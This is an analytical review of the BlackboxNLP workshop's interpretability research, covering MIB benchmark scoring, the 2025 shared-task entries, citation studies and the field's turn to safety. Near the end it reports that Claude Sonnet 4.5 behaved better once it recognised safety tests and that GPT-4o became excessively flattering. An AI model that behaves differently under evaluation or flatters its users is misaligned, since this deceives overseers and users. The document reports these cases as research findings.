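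The shift from BERT to decoder-only models probably helped too. "BERT" appears in 8 of the 32 archival titles from 2020, counting variants such as mBERT, and in none of the 35 from 2024. By then most researchers studied decoder-only models such as GPT-2 and Llama, which predict each word from the words before it. These models are convenient for patching because researchers can measure its effect by the change in the next word's probability. The new models were not essential, though, since Geiger and colleagues had shown that patching also works on BERT.

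Large decoder-only models also made behavioural tests easier, since researchers can ask them questions directly. Such tests are often the only option for models that companies offer only through an interface. When Funakura, Kim and Mineshima tested how well GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 translate sentences into logic, they had to judge the models by their output. This may be why behavioural tests did not decline when probing and attribution did.

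New tools arrived too late to have started the shift. At the 2024 workshop, where papers using interventions were already the largest group, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues presented *Gemma Scope*, a large collection of pretrained sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They released it because the cost of training sparse autoencoders had held back research outside industry. Attribution patching first appeared in the proceedings that year. Both tools reduced the computation that later studies needed, but papers using interventions outside the shared task were no more common in 2025 than in 2024.

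The arrival of people from the mechanistic interpretability community is the explanation that best fits the timing. In 2022, a year before the call for papers mentioned their field, the organisers invited Catherine Olsson of Anthropic to give a keynote. Olsson spoke about induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicting what followed it. The evidence that these heads explain how models learn from their prompts was causal for small models but only correlational for larger ones. David Bau of Northeastern University also gave a keynote that year, on changing facts in a language model by editing its weights.

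Neel Nanda spoke at the workshop the next year, and in 2024 four of the ten papers on interventions and circuits had Nanda, Arthur Conmy or Can Rager as a co-author. Even without those four, the number of such papers tripled from two in 2022 to six in 2024, so newcomers cannot account for all of the growth. Some of it came from researchers who had already been intervening on models. Atticus Geiger, who had patched BERT in 2020, co-wrote two of the ten papers, including the study of sentiment with Nanda.

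## The 2025 shared task and the 2026 reproducibility challenge

By 2025 researchers had many ways to find a circuit but no agreed way to tell which worked best. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) complained that researchers usually compared new methods with older ones on improvised tests, which made the field's progress hard to judge. The founders of BlackboxNLP had the same concern in 2018. In their report on the first workshop, Alishahi and colleagues asked for "formal shared or unshared tasks". In an unshared task, participants get the same material but choose their own questions. BlackboxNLP held the shared task they had wanted in 2025.

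The organisers built the 2025 shared task on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released that April. MIB's 23 authors included three of the workshop's seven organisers, Aaron Mueller, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov. One part of MIB compares methods for finding circuits. The other compares methods for finding causal variables, which are single pieces of information that a model may compute on the way to an answer, such as the carried 1 in an addition.

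### Models and tasks

MIB uses four models with public weights: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues chose two tasks that researchers had studied extensively and two that hardly anyone had studied, so that methods could not succeed just by suiting familiar cases. A fifth task appears only in the part on causal variables.

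| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to ..." |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" |
| Multiple-choice questions (MCQA) | "A box is brown. What color is a box?", with four options |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) | School science questions with four options |
| RAVEL (causal variables only) | "Paris is on the continent of ..." |

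The multiple-choice questions contain their own answers, so they test whether a model can handle the format. Looking for the mechanism behind a task makes little sense if the model cannot do the task. GPT-2 Small completes 92% of the IOI sentences correctly but answers only 6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, so MIB includes it for IOI and leaves it out for multiple choice. This leaves eleven combinations of model and task for circuits.

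Every test in MIB is a form of activation patching, so each input comes with a counterfactual, a second input that supplies the replacement activations. For the IOI sentence above, the counterfactual might have Mary give the apple, making "John" the right answer. Mueller and colleagues fixed these pairs in advance because the choice of counterfactual partly defines the task. If the second sentence used a random new name, the researcher would be studying how the model distinguishes Mary from that name rather than from John.

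Entrants could develop their methods on public data, but the ranking used a private test set, so they uploaded their circuits for the benchmark's software to score. For IOI, the private set contained names and objects that do not occur in the public sets.

### How MIB scores a circuit

MIB measures faithfulness with the formula introduced earlier for circuits in general:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

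Here C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. For the IOI example, m is log P("Mary") − log P("John"). MIB switches a component off by replacing its activation with the one from the counterfactual sentence, rather than with an average. With every component switched off, the model is in effect running on the counterfactual sentence and gives "John" the higher probability, so m(∅) is usually negative.

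Suppose m is 3 for the full model and −3 for the empty circuit, and a circuit with 20% of the connections has an m of 1.8. Its faithfulness is

(1.8 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.8

A method's result depends on how large a circuit it may keep, so MIB measures f at a range of sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. With k for the share of connections kept,

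CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, the value at which a circuit exactly matches the strength of the full model's preference for "Mary". A CMD of 0 is ideal.

The invented figures below, with only four sizes, show how two methods can each win on one score.

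| Share of connections kept | 0% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A: m | −3 | 1.8 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Method A: f | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Method B: m | −3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Method B: f | 0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 |

To approximate each area, one multiplies the width of every interval by the average height at its two ends. For method A this gives

CPR = 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.93

CMD = 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23

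Method B has a CPR of about 1.43 and a CMD of about 0.63. It kept the connections that favour the correct answer, "Mary", and dropped those that favour "John", so its circuits favour "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. These circuits show which parts of the model help with the task, but they describe the model poorly because they leave out the parts that hinder it. Mueller and colleagues introduced two scores because earlier researchers had used the word "faithfulness" both for finding the helpful parts and for describing the whole model.

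By these definitions, CPR can exceed 1 by no more than CMD when both are measured on the same circuits. Some methods in the shared task have a CPR above 2 and a CMD of 0.03. This is possible because MIB builds different circuits for the two scores, ranking connections by signed importance for CPR and by absolute importance for CMD.

Both scores also give little weight to small circuits. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections make up only a hundredth of the range, although they are the ones a person might hope to read.

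### How MIB scores a causal variable

For causal variables, MIB uses the interchange test that Geiger, Richardson and Potts applied to BERT at the 2020 workshop. In MIB, the researcher must also specify which features of the activations hold the variable.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. The base input is 17 + 25. Since 7 + 5 is 12, the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The counterfactual is 30 + 47, where the carry is 0. Putting that 0 into the first sum gives

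tens digit = 1 + 2 + 0 = 3

and the procedure now returns 32. MIB runs the model on 17 + 25 while setting the chosen features to the values they have on 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, the pair counts as a match. If it still answers 42, those features probably do not hold the carry. An answer of 77 would suggest that the swap had moved the whole sum across. The score is the percentage of pairs that match.

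An entrant has to supply a function that turns activations into features, the inverse of that function, and a list of the features that hold the variable. The features can be neurons, directions, sparse autoencoder features or something more complicated.

### The methods to beat

Of the circuit methods Mueller and colleagues tried, attribution patching with integrated gradients performed best overall. They averaged the gradient over five points between the two inputs, rather than using the gradient at a single point as standard attribution patching does. This version became the baseline for the shared task.

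Exact patching of one connection at a time did worse than this approximation in several settings. On a specially trained model whose IOI circuit is known, it scored 0.28 out of 1 at picking out the right connections, while random scores reached 0.44 and the baseline 0.71. Exact patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. It also tests each connection alone, and removing several together can have a quite different effect.

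For causal variables, distributed alignment search did best, as it had in CausalGym, and it was again the only method that learned its features from the swaps. Sparse autoencoder features were no better than plain neurons, and often slightly worse. On Gemma-2, the features for a city's country matched in 49% of cases on average, and the neurons in 53%. This is consistent with Arora, Wu and colleagues' later findings for circuits. All methods did poorly on the carry. The best reached 65% on Llama-3.1, and Mueller and colleagues considered the results for Gemma-2 no better than chance. They pointed out that the models may not carry at all, or may store the carry in a form that no linear method can find.

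### What the circuit entries changed

BlackboxNLP announced the task on 14 May 2025, with results due by 1 August. Three teams entered methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) compares them.

Most such methods work in two steps. They score every connection for importance and then choose which ones to keep. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept the baseline's approach to scoring and concentrated on the choice. They had noticed that some connections scored above zero on one sample of the training data and below zero on another. For GPT-2 on IOI, this was true of 9.1% of the connections with a non-negligible score. The sign matters because a positive connection helps the model to the right answer and a negative one gets in the way. They therefore drew ten random resamples of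 the data and computed for each connection the interval

μ ± 1.96 σ / √10

where μ is its average score and σ the spread. They kept the connection only if the whole interval lay on one side of a set threshold. With a threshold of zero, an average of 0.02 and a spread of 0.05 give 0.02 ± 0.03, so the connection would go.

They also reserved a fixed share of each circuit for the connections with the highest positive scores, because ranking by absolute score can let in too many negative ones. Finally, they replaced the usual search, which works back from the output and takes the best connection available at each step. Their alternative, integer linear programming, looks for the best set as a whole:

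maximise Σ a(e) x(e), with Σ x(e) ≤ k

Here a(e) is the score of connection e, x(e) is 1 if the circuit includes it and 0 if not, and k is now the largest number of connections allowed. Further conditions ensure that every component in the circuit has at least one incoming and one outgoing connection.

The other two teams changed the scores themselves. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, suspected that different methods favour different parts of a model and that combining them would reduce these biases. Their parallel ensemble averages the scores from three versions of attribution patching. Their sequential ensemble uses the baseline's scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that uses training to find which connections a model can do without. Their hybrid ensemble averages all four sets of scores.

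*IPE* (Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) scored whole paths from input to output instead of single connections. Suppose component A sends 1 to component B, which doubles it and sends the 2 to both the output and component C. C triples the 2 and sends 6 to the output. Removing the connection from A to B lowers the output by 2 + 6 = 8, so ordinary patching gives that connection a score of 8. *IPE* scores the two paths separately, giving 2 to A–B–output and 6 to A–B–C–output.

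In a real model, they remove the message the first component sends along the path, calculate how this changes the next component's output, pass on only that change, and repeat this to the end of the path. There are too many paths to test them all, so they search backwards from the output and extend a path only while its effect stays above a threshold. To check the method, they compared its result with the IOI circuit that earlier researchers had worked out by hand in GPT-2. The method found 97.5% of that circuit's components and 47.6% of its connections. These figures do not measure how much else the method included, and a circuit containing the whole model would score 100% on both.

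### How much the circuit entries gained

To enter the final ranking, a team had to cover three settings that need relatively little computing power. For each setting, the table gives CPR and then CMD on the private test set, with the strongest of the three ensembles.

| Method | GPT-2, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, MCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.73 / 0.01 | 1.15 / 0.05 |
| Better edge selection | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
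| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
| Isolating path effects | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / 0.54 |

The hybrid ensemble has the highest CPR in every column. It raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.83, but about three quarters of that gain came from GPT-2. Its average CMD was 0.03, the same as the baseline's. Mondorf and colleagues tuned edge pruning to minimize CMD minus CPR, and since CPR varies far more, the tuning probably optimized CPR almost exclusively. The simpler parallel ensemble failed on the multiple-choice questions, where its CPR dropped to 0.79, so averaging a good method with weaker ones can evidently worsen its results.

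Isolating path effects did very well on GPT-2 and badly on Qwen-2.5, where random circuits have a CPR of about 0.28 and a CMD of about 0.72. Brunello and colleagues think their search found too few paths, because Qwen-2.5 has more layers and the number of paths grows very fast with depth. The benchmark may also have put them at a disadvantage because it accepts only scores for connections. They had to score each connection by summing the scores of its paths, which discards much of the information the method produced.

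The improved edge selection did no better than the baseline in these three settings. Nikankin and colleagues ran their own comparison of their method with the usual search in six settings on the public test set. Each score improved in four settings and got worse in two, and all the worse results were with Gemma-2. The gains in CMD were below 5%, and the largest gain in CPR was from 2.27 to 2.51. On the validation data, filtering out unstable connections raised CPR in all six settings but made CMD for Qwen-2.5 on IOI eleven times worse. With integer programming already in use, reserving a share for positive connections made no difference in four of the six settings.

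Their most informative result came from early experiments, in which integer programming found sets of connections with much higher total scores than the usual search did, but the circuits were not much more faithful. The weak point is probably the scores, so a better search will not help much. Integer programming also becomes very slow as the number of connections grows.

Only this team went beyond the three required settings, covering nine of the eleven. With Llama-3.1, its CPR on IOI was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for the baseline, and its CMD on the multiple-choice questions was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline. No team submitted results for the settings that combine Llama-3.1 with the science questions, where the baseline had the most room for improvement.

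Arad and colleagues overstated the results when they concluded that all the entries matched or beat the strongest baselines. They present their figures as results on the private test set, but their baseline numbers are those that Mondorf and colleagues list for the public set. Using the private baselines changes some of the comparisons. For Qwen-2.5 on IOI, better edge selection has a CPR of 1.71, which beats the public baseline of 1.63 but not the private one of 1.73.

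Differences of this size may be noise. The private set for the multiple-choice task has only 50 questions, and the published score tables give no margins of error. The baseline is also in some doubt, since Mondorf and colleagues warned that they could not exactly reproduce the published figures. For GPT-2 on IOI, Nikankin and colleagues measured a CPR of 2.49 on the public test set with the usual search, whereas the published baseline is 1.85. That gap is about 40 times as large as the improvement they reported in that setting. Details of the set-up may explain it, but until someone identifies them, small gains on this benchmark are weak evidence of a better method.

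### The entry on causal variables

Only one team, Hirlimann and colleagues, entered the part on causal variables. They extended distributed alignment search, which is linear, with nonlinear steps during training. Their "nonlinear" version adds a small neural network, and their "orthogonal" version only applies a nonlinear function that compresses the values. The table shows the percentage of matching pairs for Llama-3.1, averaged over layers. A dash means they did not enter that version.

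| Variable | Alignment search | Orthogonal | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 | 84 | 83 |
| City's country | 58 | 70 | 70 |
| City's language | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the right option | 77 | – | 81 |
| Carry in addition | 54 | 53 | – |

The gains on cities are much larger than most of the gains on circuits. The one version entered made no progress on the carry, where Mueller and colleagues had hoped nonlinear features would help.

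Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and colleagues showing that a sufficiently flexible function can find almost any variable in a model, including ones that the model does not contain. Hewitt and Liang had already designed their control tasks to catch probes that did this. The simpler orthogonal version did about as well as the nonlinear one, which is mildly reassuring because the orthogonal version has less capacity to find such spurious variables. Arad and colleagues still wanted further checks before treating the new features as real.

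### Who took part

Arad and colleagues counted four teams and ten methods. However, eight of the nine people behind the entry on causal variables also worked on the ensembles, so the entries came from only three groups, at LMU Munich, the Polytechnic University of Milan and the Technion. The Technion team included two of the workshop's organisers, Arad and Belinkov, and two more of MIB's creators, so only the Munich and Milan groups were independent of the people who ran the workshop and built MIB.

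The overlap is awkward because the organisers and MIB's creators were also the judges. According to BlackboxNLP, they were to assess each method's novelty and effectiveness. Arad and colleagues named no winner and wrote that the best method seemed to depend on which score was used.

The low turnout was probably due to limited time and computing power rather than a lack of reward, since the organisers had promised to publish entrants' reports in the proceedings. Entrants had eleven weeks, and two of the three circuit teams covered only the minimum of three settings. Arad and colleagues suggested that memory limits or a lack of processors before the deadline might explain the gaps in the results.

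The shared task produced three system papers, too few to establish a ranking of methods or regular use of the benchmark. Interest in the subject was wider than that, since eight archival papers outside the shared task at the same workshop used interventions or traced circuits. Most were studies of a particular model or behaviour, for which an existing method may be good enough. The public leaderboard stayed open after the workshop, so researchers can still add results.

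### The 2026 reproducibility challenge

The 2026 challenge was closer to the unshared task the founders had mentioned. Entrants chose a published paper and tested how robust its results were, instead of competing on one benchmark. BlackboxNLP took the idea from the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers re-examine papers from leading machine learning conferences.

The organisers cited several worrying results. Méloux and colleagues had reported in 2025 that probes, saliency scores, sparse autoencoders and causal analysis can all produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Zhang and Bowman had reported this problem with probes at the first workshop, and the newer work extended it to the methods meant to replace them. Gurnee had found that the errors sparse autoencoders make in reconstructing activations are unlike ordinary noise. The organisers also cited a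 more hopeful result from Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, who showed that sparse autoencoders work well for steering if one picks the right features.

The organisers' references support their complaint that such work is hard to publish, since two of the critical studies, including Gurnee's, appeared as LessWrong posts.

Entrants could work on one or more of four themes:

| Theme | What entrants could do |
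|---|---|
| Baselines | Tune the original comparison methods properly, strengthen trivial ones, or add recent competitors |
| Ablation | Use the original code to remove parts of a method and see which ones produce the result |
| Generalisability | Repeat the study with other models, tasks or software |
| Evaluation | Apply different measures, or ask people whether the method is useful in practice |

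The 2025 entries show why each of these is worth doing. For example, the GPT-2 results for isolating path effects gave no reason to expect the method's scores on Qwen-2.5.

The challenge had no leaderboard and no scoring formula. Entrants used the submission page for the special track on reproducibility, which had double-blind review. In their call for papers, the organisers particularly encouraged random baselines, tests on other datasets and model configurations, and effect sizes, which show how large a difference is. Reviewers presumably looked for these. Entrants could register their interest by 30 June 2026 and had to submit by the end of July.

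This format requires much less work from entrants than the shared task did. A student with one processor can rerun a single paper's code, and a negative result is as welcome as a positive one. Because entrants choose which papers to check, even a large set of entries would not show what share of interpretability findings can be reproduced. The organisers wrote that they aimed to enrich earlier work, not to question its validity. That may have made authors more willing to cooperate, but a failed replication does call the original result into question.

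Published results from the challenge are hard to find, so it is not yet clear how many people entered, which papers they chose or which of the original findings held up.

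## What the track's papers have changed in the rest of NLP

Interpretability research is often criticised for rarely helping anyone build a better model. A researcher may show how a model makes a verb agree with the plural noun "keys", for example, without changing how engineers train the next model. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes several versions of this complaint. Some sceptics think that AI is a branch of engineering and needs results more than theories. Others would welcome useful theories but see little sign that they contributed to recent advances in data selection, network design and fine-tuning.

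The main test of the criticism is *From Insights to Actions*, in which Mosbach and colleagues combined a citation analysis with a survey and a close look at influential papers. They studied only the effect on NLP research, not the effect on regulation or users' trust.

### Who cites interpretability papers

The researchers began with 9,248 papers published at ACL and EMNLP between 2018 and 2023. They used the academic search engine Semantic Scholar to add the papers that cite them or are cited by them. The resulting citation graph has 185,384 papers and 786,376 citations.

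They took the tracks of the ACL and EMNLP papers from conference schedules and program chairs' records. For all the other papers, they used the classifier described earlier, which predicts a paper's track from its title and abstract. They had added BlackboxNLP papers to its training data to give it more varied examples of interpretability work. In one check, they compared its predictions with their own labels for 556 papers. Its precision was 1.0, meaning that every paper it labelled as interpretability was labelled correctly. But its recall was 0.42, so it missed more than half of the interpretability papers.

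Mosbach and colleagues argue that these misses make their positive results conservative. That doesn't hold for one of their main claims, that most citations to interpretability papers come from outside the field, because a missed interpretability paper counts as an outside paper. The problem may be larger than they realised. The classifier made 68 errors in the check, and with perfect precision all 68 must be missed interpretability papers. A recall of 0.42 then implies a total of about

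68 / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 117

interpretability papers, although they describe the sample as containing 50. The rest were presumably among the papers they had selected as outside work.

The claim also holds in a check that does not need the classifier. ACL and EMNLP papers with known tracks cited papers in the interpretability and analysis track 2,283 times. Of these citations, 846 (37%) came from the track itself and the rest came from other tracks. That 37% was in the middle of the range across tracks. Citation rates varied widely between other tracks. Interpretability and analysis papers made up 11.2% of the references in the large language models track but only 1.3% in sentiment analysis.

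### Citation success and centrality

A few famous papers collect most of the citations in any field, which makes averages misleading. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index (CSI), which compares two groups of papers, A and B, from the same year:

CSI = P(a random paper from A has more citations than a random paper from B)

Suppose three interpretability papers have 2, 10 and 40 citations and three translation papers have 1, 8 and 300. There are nine ways to pair an interpretability paper with a translation paper. The interpretability paper has more citations in five of them, so the index is 5/9, or about 56%, even though the translation papers average 103 citations and the interpretability papers average about 17.

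In 2023, a randomly chosen paper from the interpretability and analysis track had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen machine translation paper. This was a modest lead, since 50% would mean no difference. Only the ethics and large language models tracks did better that year.

The other measure, betweenness centrality, shows how often a paper lies on the shortest route between two others in the citation graph. For a paper v it is

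BC(v) = Σ σ(s,t through v) / σ(s,t)

where the sum runs over all pairs of other papers s and t, and σ counts the shortest chains of citations between them. If two such chains link a dialogue paper to a summarization paper, and one of them passes through a study of BERT, that pair adds ½ to the study's score. Researchers usually divide the total by the number of pairs, so the scores are tiny.

Among ACL and EMNLP papers since 2020, the interpretability track had a median centrality of 1.23 × 10⁻⁷, second only to the large language models track at 1.95 × 10⁻⁷. Mosbach and colleagues concluded that interpretability papers help to connect different parts of NLP. The correlation between centrality and citation counts was only 0.328, so centrality captures information that citation counts miss.

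It is less clear that a central paper has changed anything. Researchers in dialogue and summarization may mention the same study of BERT in their introductions and then ignore it. The track may also be central partly because EMNLP's 2023 track on language modelling was counted as interpretability, and papers on large language models were the most central of all.

### What researchers said

The survey ran from March to June 2024 and received 138 responses. Interpretability and analysis work was important to 133 of the respondents. The most common reason, chosen by 90%, was that it helps people understand what models can and cannot do. Half chose the reason that it helps improve models' capabilities.

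Most respondents also agreed that progress in NLP over the previous five years would have been slower without findings from interpretability research, but not that it would have been impossible.

Only nine people reported no influence on their own work. The table lists the most common kinds of influence separately for people who work on interpretability and people who do not.

| Effect on the respondent's work | Work on interpretability | Do not |
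|---|---|---|
| Provides research ideas | 91% | 60% |
| Changes their view of what models can do | 77% | 65% |
| Helps them explain their own results | 64% | 59% |

Among survey respondents, 72% considered interpretability very important for work on bias, and 63% considered it very important for work on reasoning and factual knowledge. Although respondents mostly like the research, 31% considered it unimportant for engineering large language models, the highest figure for any of the five subjects in the survey.

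Respondents to the survey were probably more favourable to interpretability work than NLP researchers in general. Mosbach and colleagues advertised the survey through their own networks, social media and mailing lists, and anyone could choose to answer. About 39% of respondents worked on interpretability or related questions about how language models behave, while the track accounted for about 7% of papers. PhD students made up 41% of the sample, and only one respondent was an NLP practitioner outside research, so the survey provides little evidence about companies that build products.

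People who work on interpretability, those who read more of it than of other subjects, and those who often use its concepts all rated its effect on progress lower than others did, so enthusiasm within the field does not explain the whole result. They may have given lower ratings because they know the field better. Mosbach and colleagues suggest another possibility, that outsiders read only the best-known papers while insiders also read the average ones.

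A quarter of those who answered a question about what was missing wanted a more unified picture rather than separate findings about individual behaviours. The next most common complaints were that the work had little practical use, did not improve models and gave no guidance on what to do. One in ten mentioned the lack of agreement on which methods to trust, the problem BlackboxNLP's founders had raised in 2018.

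### A closer look at influential papers

To find out what kind of influence the work had, two of the researchers read the titles and abstracts of several hundred papers and coded their themes by hand. They relied on a Semantic Scholar label that separates "highly influential" citations from passing mentions.

They first looked at the 50 most cited papers outside interpretability, which include BART, a pretrained language model, and HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. Interpretability work had strongly influenced 22 of them but not the other 28. Many of the 28 cited interpretability papers but apparently did not depend on them. This is the best evidence for the criticism, since these papers supplied the models and datasets that much of the field used.

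The figure of 28 may be somewhat too high, because the classifier missed many interpretability papers and so probably missed some influences. Some of the 50 were also too early to benefit much. HotpotQA, for example, appeared in 2018, the year of the first BlackboxNLP workshop and two years before the track existed.

Mosbach and colleagues also examined 456 papers from outside interpretability that had been strongly influenced by the ten most cited interpretability papers. More than a third proposed new methods. For example, several new ways of giving a model examples in its prompt drew on an analysis by Min and colleagues of how such examples work. Mosbach and colleagues present these papers as counterexamples to the claim that interpretability does not lead to better models.

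They are counterexamples to the strongest form of that claim, but a third is not a remarkable share. New methods were also a theme in 32% of the 50 most cited outside papers, more than half of which were not strongly influenced by interpretability. Many of the new methods were meant to reduce bias, and the papers proposing them cited datasets by Nangia and colleagues and by Nadeem and colleagues that measure stereotypes in models. A researcher can test a method on such a dataset without learning anything about how a model works inside. The results are therefore better evidence that the track's broad subject, "interpretability and analysis", is useful than that probes or circuits are.

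The initial set of papers also left out BlackboxNLP, the large machine learning conferences, and the blogs and forums where the mechanistic interpretability community publishes. Work from these places entered the graph only if it cited, or was cited by, an ACL or EMNLP paper. The graph could easily omit a blog post's influence on the design of a model described at a machine learning conference.

### Readers outside NLP

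Citations within research cannot show whether anyone else uses the work. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, looked at patents, news and social media, and policy documents as well as academic citations. The study used GPT-4o to sort 21,104 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL into 25 topics, then computed

impact = average mentions per paper on the topic / average mentions per paper overall

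so that a value above 1 means more attention than average. Interpretability scored above 1 in the media and in policy documents. Language modelling was the only topic above 1 in all four domains, so interpretability must have been no better than average in patents, academic citations or both. The topics that patents drew on most included information retrieval, speech and translation, which lead more directly to products.

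This pattern fits a subject that helps people discuss models more than build them. However, Zhang found only 1,223 mentions in policy documents across all the topics, so a few popular papers could have a large effect on the policy result.

Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, asked which interpretability methods people in other fields use. They collected 14,676 papers and had a language model pick out the 2,009 relevant ones and label each paper's method. One of them checked 100 papers by hand and found that over 90% of the labels were correct. The table shows the share of papers involving large language models that used each method in 2023 and 2024.

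| Method | NLP | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations that the model writes itself | 30.8% | 48.7% |
| Scores for parts of the input, such as saliency | 19.4% | 24.3% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 15.2% | 2.6% |
| Probing | 10.6% | 3.5% |

Other fields found little use for the methods that now attract the most attention at BlackboxNLP. A list of attention heads does not help a doctor who wants to know why a model made a prediction about one patient. The exception was neuroscience, where 64% of papers used probing because it lets researchers compare models' activations with brain recordings.

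Convenience seems to matter as much as need. Many researchers outside NLP use LIME and SHAP, which score parts of the input and come as well-documented software packages. Asking a model to explain itself is easier still. Calderon and Reichart worry about the popularity of such explanations because it is doubtful that they describe how the model reached its answer. Researchers in the track have studied this problem for years, but the people who most need their findings mostly use other tools.

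### Has interpretability improved any models?

The best example of a better design comes from induction heads, the pattern-continuing attention heads described earlier. State-space models, an alternative to transformers, had no such mechanism. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) say in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that this finding directly influenced Mamba, a state-space model that can select what to keep in its memory. Potts credits the same finding with improving two other state-space models, H3 and BASED. But induction heads were discovered in the Circuits threads, so this success belongs to interpretability in general and not to the ACL track.

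At EMNLP 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that some layers of a transformer work like a lookup table, in which a pattern in the text triggers a stored piece of information. Meng and colleagues built on this idea to develop a way to change individual facts in a model by editing its weights. Orgad and colleagues consider such targeted repairs one of the field's most useful results, though they acknowledge that these repairs are not yet fully practical.

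Potts goes further and argues that all major innovations depend on extensive analysis of how networks behave, including informal analysis by engineers. This is probably true, but defining analysis so broadly makes the criticism almost impossible to test, because any engineer who looks at why a model failed counts as doing interpretability. The critics ask whether the specialised methods in interpretability papers add anything to what engineers would do anyway.

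A fair assessment of the track's influence requires comparing interpretability methods with simpler ones. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark, did this for steering and found that prompting or fine-tuning a model often worked better than interpretability methods. Orgad and colleagues want such comparisons to become standard. They call a paper actionable if its findings guide a decision outside interpretability research. They judge it by how precisely it describes the action and how well it tests the benefit, so a paper that ends by suggesting its findings "could inform safety research" would score low on both.

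They blame the shortage of such papers partly on incentives, because reviewers accept new methods without asking for an application and may dismiss an application as mere engineering. Even at a workshop on actionable interpretability, held at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025, 21.8% of submissions were marked insufficiently actionable by at least one reviewer.

Mosbach is also an author of the 2026 paper by Orgad and colleagues, which gives a less positive account of the 2024 study. It cites the study as showing that the field's influence is mainly conceptual and that most citations do not credit the work with changes to training, architecture or evaluation. This interpretation is reasonable but goes beyond the data. The 2024 study found that other papers cited influential interpretability work mostly as background, but it did not check whether each citation reflected a change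 in how someone trained a model.

### The turn towards safety applications

Potts conceded in August 2025 that interpretability had no known safety successes. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knew, neither step required finding a circuit in the model.

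Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had dropped to zero. The model had also become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The intervention made the tests useful again and needed only a rough understanding of the model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, use this case to explain why their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks.

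The DeepMind team now tries to measure progress on tasks with a clear practical result. It regrets spending much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations more accurately, because better scores did not show what the autoencoders were useful for. The team learned far more from practical tests. It had expected probes built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was largely false. Autoencoders also did poorly at making models unlearn information.

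Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, moving over the past year towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss misbehaviour. The team also investigates why models have misbehaved, which often depends on what was happening inside them at the time. These uses give companies a practical reason to look inside models, even if this never makes them more capable.

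The change of direction has critics. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that the field has made a lot of progress on ambitious understanding in the past few years and should value rigour more instead of giving up. It identifies incentives as the obstacle. Few people want to write a paper about a circuit that passes a stricter test, because it looks no more impressive than an earlier one that passed an easier test. The BlackboxNLP reproducibility challenge is an attempt to address much the same problem.

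### Understanding for its own sake

Some respondents to the 2024 survey rejected its premise that interpretability should be judged by its effect on the rest of NLP. One wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me." Another objected that the wider field of AI had, for social reasons, settled on a narrow idea of usefulness centred on performance.

David Bau, who gave a keynote at BlackboxNLP in 2022, made the case at greater length in *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), a reply to the DeepMind team. Bau recounts that in 1600 Venetian glassmakers were making spectacles, an extremely useful product. Galileo used the same glass to build a telescope, and the Venetian senate doubled his salary because the telescope could spot distant ships. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no such practical use, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks language models offer a similar opportunity because they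 are the first thinking things besides ourselves that we can take apart. He argues that researchers should use them to ask what thinking is.

A reader objected that Galileo was hardly idle, since he already cared whether the Earth moved around the Sun and hoped the telescope would help settle it. Bau agreed and revised the text. The revised argument is more convincing but harder for researchers to meet, because it justifies only curiosity about important questions, so it doesn't cover every study of an attention head.

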